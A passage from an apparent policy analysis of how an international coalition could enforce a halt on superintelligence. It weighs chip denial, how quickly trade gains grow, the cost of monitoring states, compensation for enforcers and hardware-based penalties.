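The condition multiplies *V* by Δp, the difference that one member makes, so a high *V* alone is not enough. Suppose every government values preventing superintelligence at $1 trillion. If Dutch controls on lithography machines raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points, they would be worth $200 billion to the Netherlands, far more than ASML's sales to China. A medium-sized country that refused to buy the violator's AI services might raise the chance by only a tenth of a point, so its refusal would be worth $1 billion to it. If the services saved it $5 billion,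 it would sensibly keep buying them, even if it were as frightened as the Dutch. A shared danger therefore helps to keep a few indispensable suppliers in the coalition but is much less effective at keeping a large group of customers in it.

Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a violator would need new ones, whereas an oil exporter can keep selling from the same wells. A country that started with 100,000 advanced chips and lost a fifth of them every year would have about 33,000 after five years. But if the computing needed for a given model still fell each year to a third of the previous year's level, those chips could do what would take about 8 million today. Ageing therefore helps the enforcers only if they can also slow research. MIRI thinks that a country with little computing power would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage, which is plausible because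 testing new methods takes chips too.

Denying a violator chips also spares civilians most of the hardship that an embargo on its wider trade would cause. This advantage could shrink as hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI.

A campaign against a particular violator might also be short. Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of cheating has five days to explain itself and, once the Council approves an inspection, 24 hours to admit inspectors. If a state were close to superintelligence, the crisis would probably end within months, through surrender, attack or the violator's success. But members would have to deny chips to countries outside the agreement for as long as the halt lasted, possibly decades.

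### How fast the gains grow

The condition for staying in a coalition compares the benefit of staying with *G*, the gain from trading with the target, and both can grow. Suppose the benefit starts at *k* times the gain, the gain grows by a fraction *g* each year and the benefit by a fraction *b*. If *g* is larger than *b*, the gain overtakes the benefit after

t = ln(k) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + b)) years

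The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Yearly growth of the gain from trading | Yearly growth of the benefit of staying | Years until the gain overtakes, if the benefit starts at 4 times the gain | The same, starting at 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 47 | 70 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 50% | Never | Never |

A gain that grows 3 percent a year, like the trade of an ordinary economy, takes about 47 years to overtake the benefit. One that grows 50 percent a year takes about 3.4 years. If the gain grows 50 percent a year and the benefit grows 40 percent, the coalition lasts about 20 years, because its lifespan depends on the difference between the two growth rates. The starting point matters much less when the gain grows quickly. Doubling the initial benefit adds 23 years if the gain grows 3 percent a year, but only 1.7 years if it grows 50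 percent.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. According to Rodriguez and Cox, OpenAI's revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and a gain growing that fast would overtake a fixed benefit in 15 months. But one company's revenue during a race is a poor guide to what a country would gain by tolerating a violator during a halt. If chip denial worked, the violator's products would improve more slowly, and so *G* would grow more slowly.

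Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a related problem, in which growing computing power makes cheating harder to stop. In the model, one country is six months behind the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Both countries then agree to pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work one year into the pause, it would catch up in 8.6 months. If it resumed after two years, it would need 5.7 months.

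The other side has to discover the cheating before then, so monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes cooperation impossible from the start. Halving it extends cooperation to 31.8 months, which is still well short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

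Gan assumed the values each country places on winning, surviving and controlling AI, so the dates deserve little weight. The model also covers only two countries watching each other and leaves out third countries that give up trade to enforce the agreement. Its more useful result is that an agreement can weaken because the time to respond gets shorter, even if no country has become more eager to cheat.

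### Whether governments believe the danger

The security benefit of staying in the coalition depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control of AI would do little harm compared with the value of winning, both race. If they think the harm would be great enough, each prefers to pause even if the other races. At levels of harm in between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In another case, the leader pauses while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

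Sanctions would matter most in the last two cases. A state that was certain of the danger would need no threats, while one that dismissed it would see the agreement as an attempt to keep it behind, as China sees the chip controls. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite expert statements and opinion polls. This is weak evidence about enforcement, because people can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without being willing to make the large sacrifice of refusing a cheap AI service for ten years.

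An advance in AI could increase both the temptation and the fear. A model that designed new medicines on its own would be worth more to its customers, but that skill would also suggest it could design weapons. A government that noticed both the value and the danger might be in the third row of the table, while one that noticed only the value would be in the second.

If the agreement worked, so that nobody built superintelligence and no disaster occurred, some governments would probably conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. Similarly, many people thought the sanctions on Iraq were failing while they were still keeping weapons out. A serious AI accident could instead reunite a coalition, as Hussein Kamel's defection briefly did in 1995.

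Enforcers who only had to deny chips would probably tire later than those who sanctioned Iran's oil, provided that China took part and the research ban held. Enforcers who had to give up a violator's superior AI services would probably tire sooner, because each would lose a lot and make little difference. Both judgements are inferences from the condition for staying in a coalition and a handful of cases, since nobody has yet tried a campaign that requires enforcers to give up AI services.

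### Remedies from the earlier campaigns

If the gain from trading grows quickly, a remedy has to grow with it, and shared access to AI comes closest to doing so. Under MIRI's draft, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get help with the cost of monitoring. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares this kind of arrangement to the nuclear nonproliferation bargain, in which countries that gave up the bomb received access to nuclear power. The benefit to members would increase as more of their industries learned to use AI. But the draft freezes the abilities of general-purpose models, so a violator's models could still become more capable than the shared ones.

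Sharing also gives every member chips that it could misuse after leaving. The clause on surrendering hardware is meant to prevent this, but a departing government might refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that North Korea left the nuclear treaty and that the sanctions did not stop its programme.

Compensation would suit the chip campaign best. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allies. The chip coalition would have fewer large claimants than the Iraq campaign, in which 21 countries asked for help under Article 50. ASML's 2024 sales to China were worth less than the $16 billion donors pledged to countries hurt by the Iraq embargo, and replacing lost profit would cost less than replacing lost sales. But payments would have to continue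 for the whole halt, and donors were losing interest in Iraq's neighbours within two years. Compensating every customer of a violator's AI services would be hopeless, because nearly every country could make a claim.

Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran without Russian or Chinese consent, but it could not make either country enforce them. Some penalties proposed for AI might avoid that problem because they would not depend on customs services to keep enforcing them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests building penalties into hardware, either by revoking the licences that chips need to run or by having chips switch themselves off when they exceed a limit. Kokotajlo proposes giving each power a switch that can disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada,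 where a rival could destroy them with less risk of a world war.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that one side could secretly learn to bypass such devices on its own chips. The other side might then take longer to unlock its chips, which would give the cheat more time to build a lead. Governments might also refuse to rely on data centres that a rival could shut down during an unrelated dispute. And a switch inside a violator's chips would not give its customers a reason to stop buying from it.

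The MIRI draft improves on the Security Council most in monitoring. The agreement's technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned, and each would also run its own intelligence effort. Neither could therefore end all monitoring with one veto, as Russia ended the North Korea panel. But surprise inspections need the consensus of the agreement's own Council, so either power could keep inspectors out of its suspicious sites. The draft could fix this by copying snapback and letting an inspection go ahead unless the Council votes to stop it.

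The draft does much less for the other enforcers. The coalition could not deny anyone chips without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, yet these four would have to take American and Chinese findings largely on trust. Scher and colleagues would let the Council admit states with particular leverage over AI development, but under the consensus rule each new member would gain a veto.
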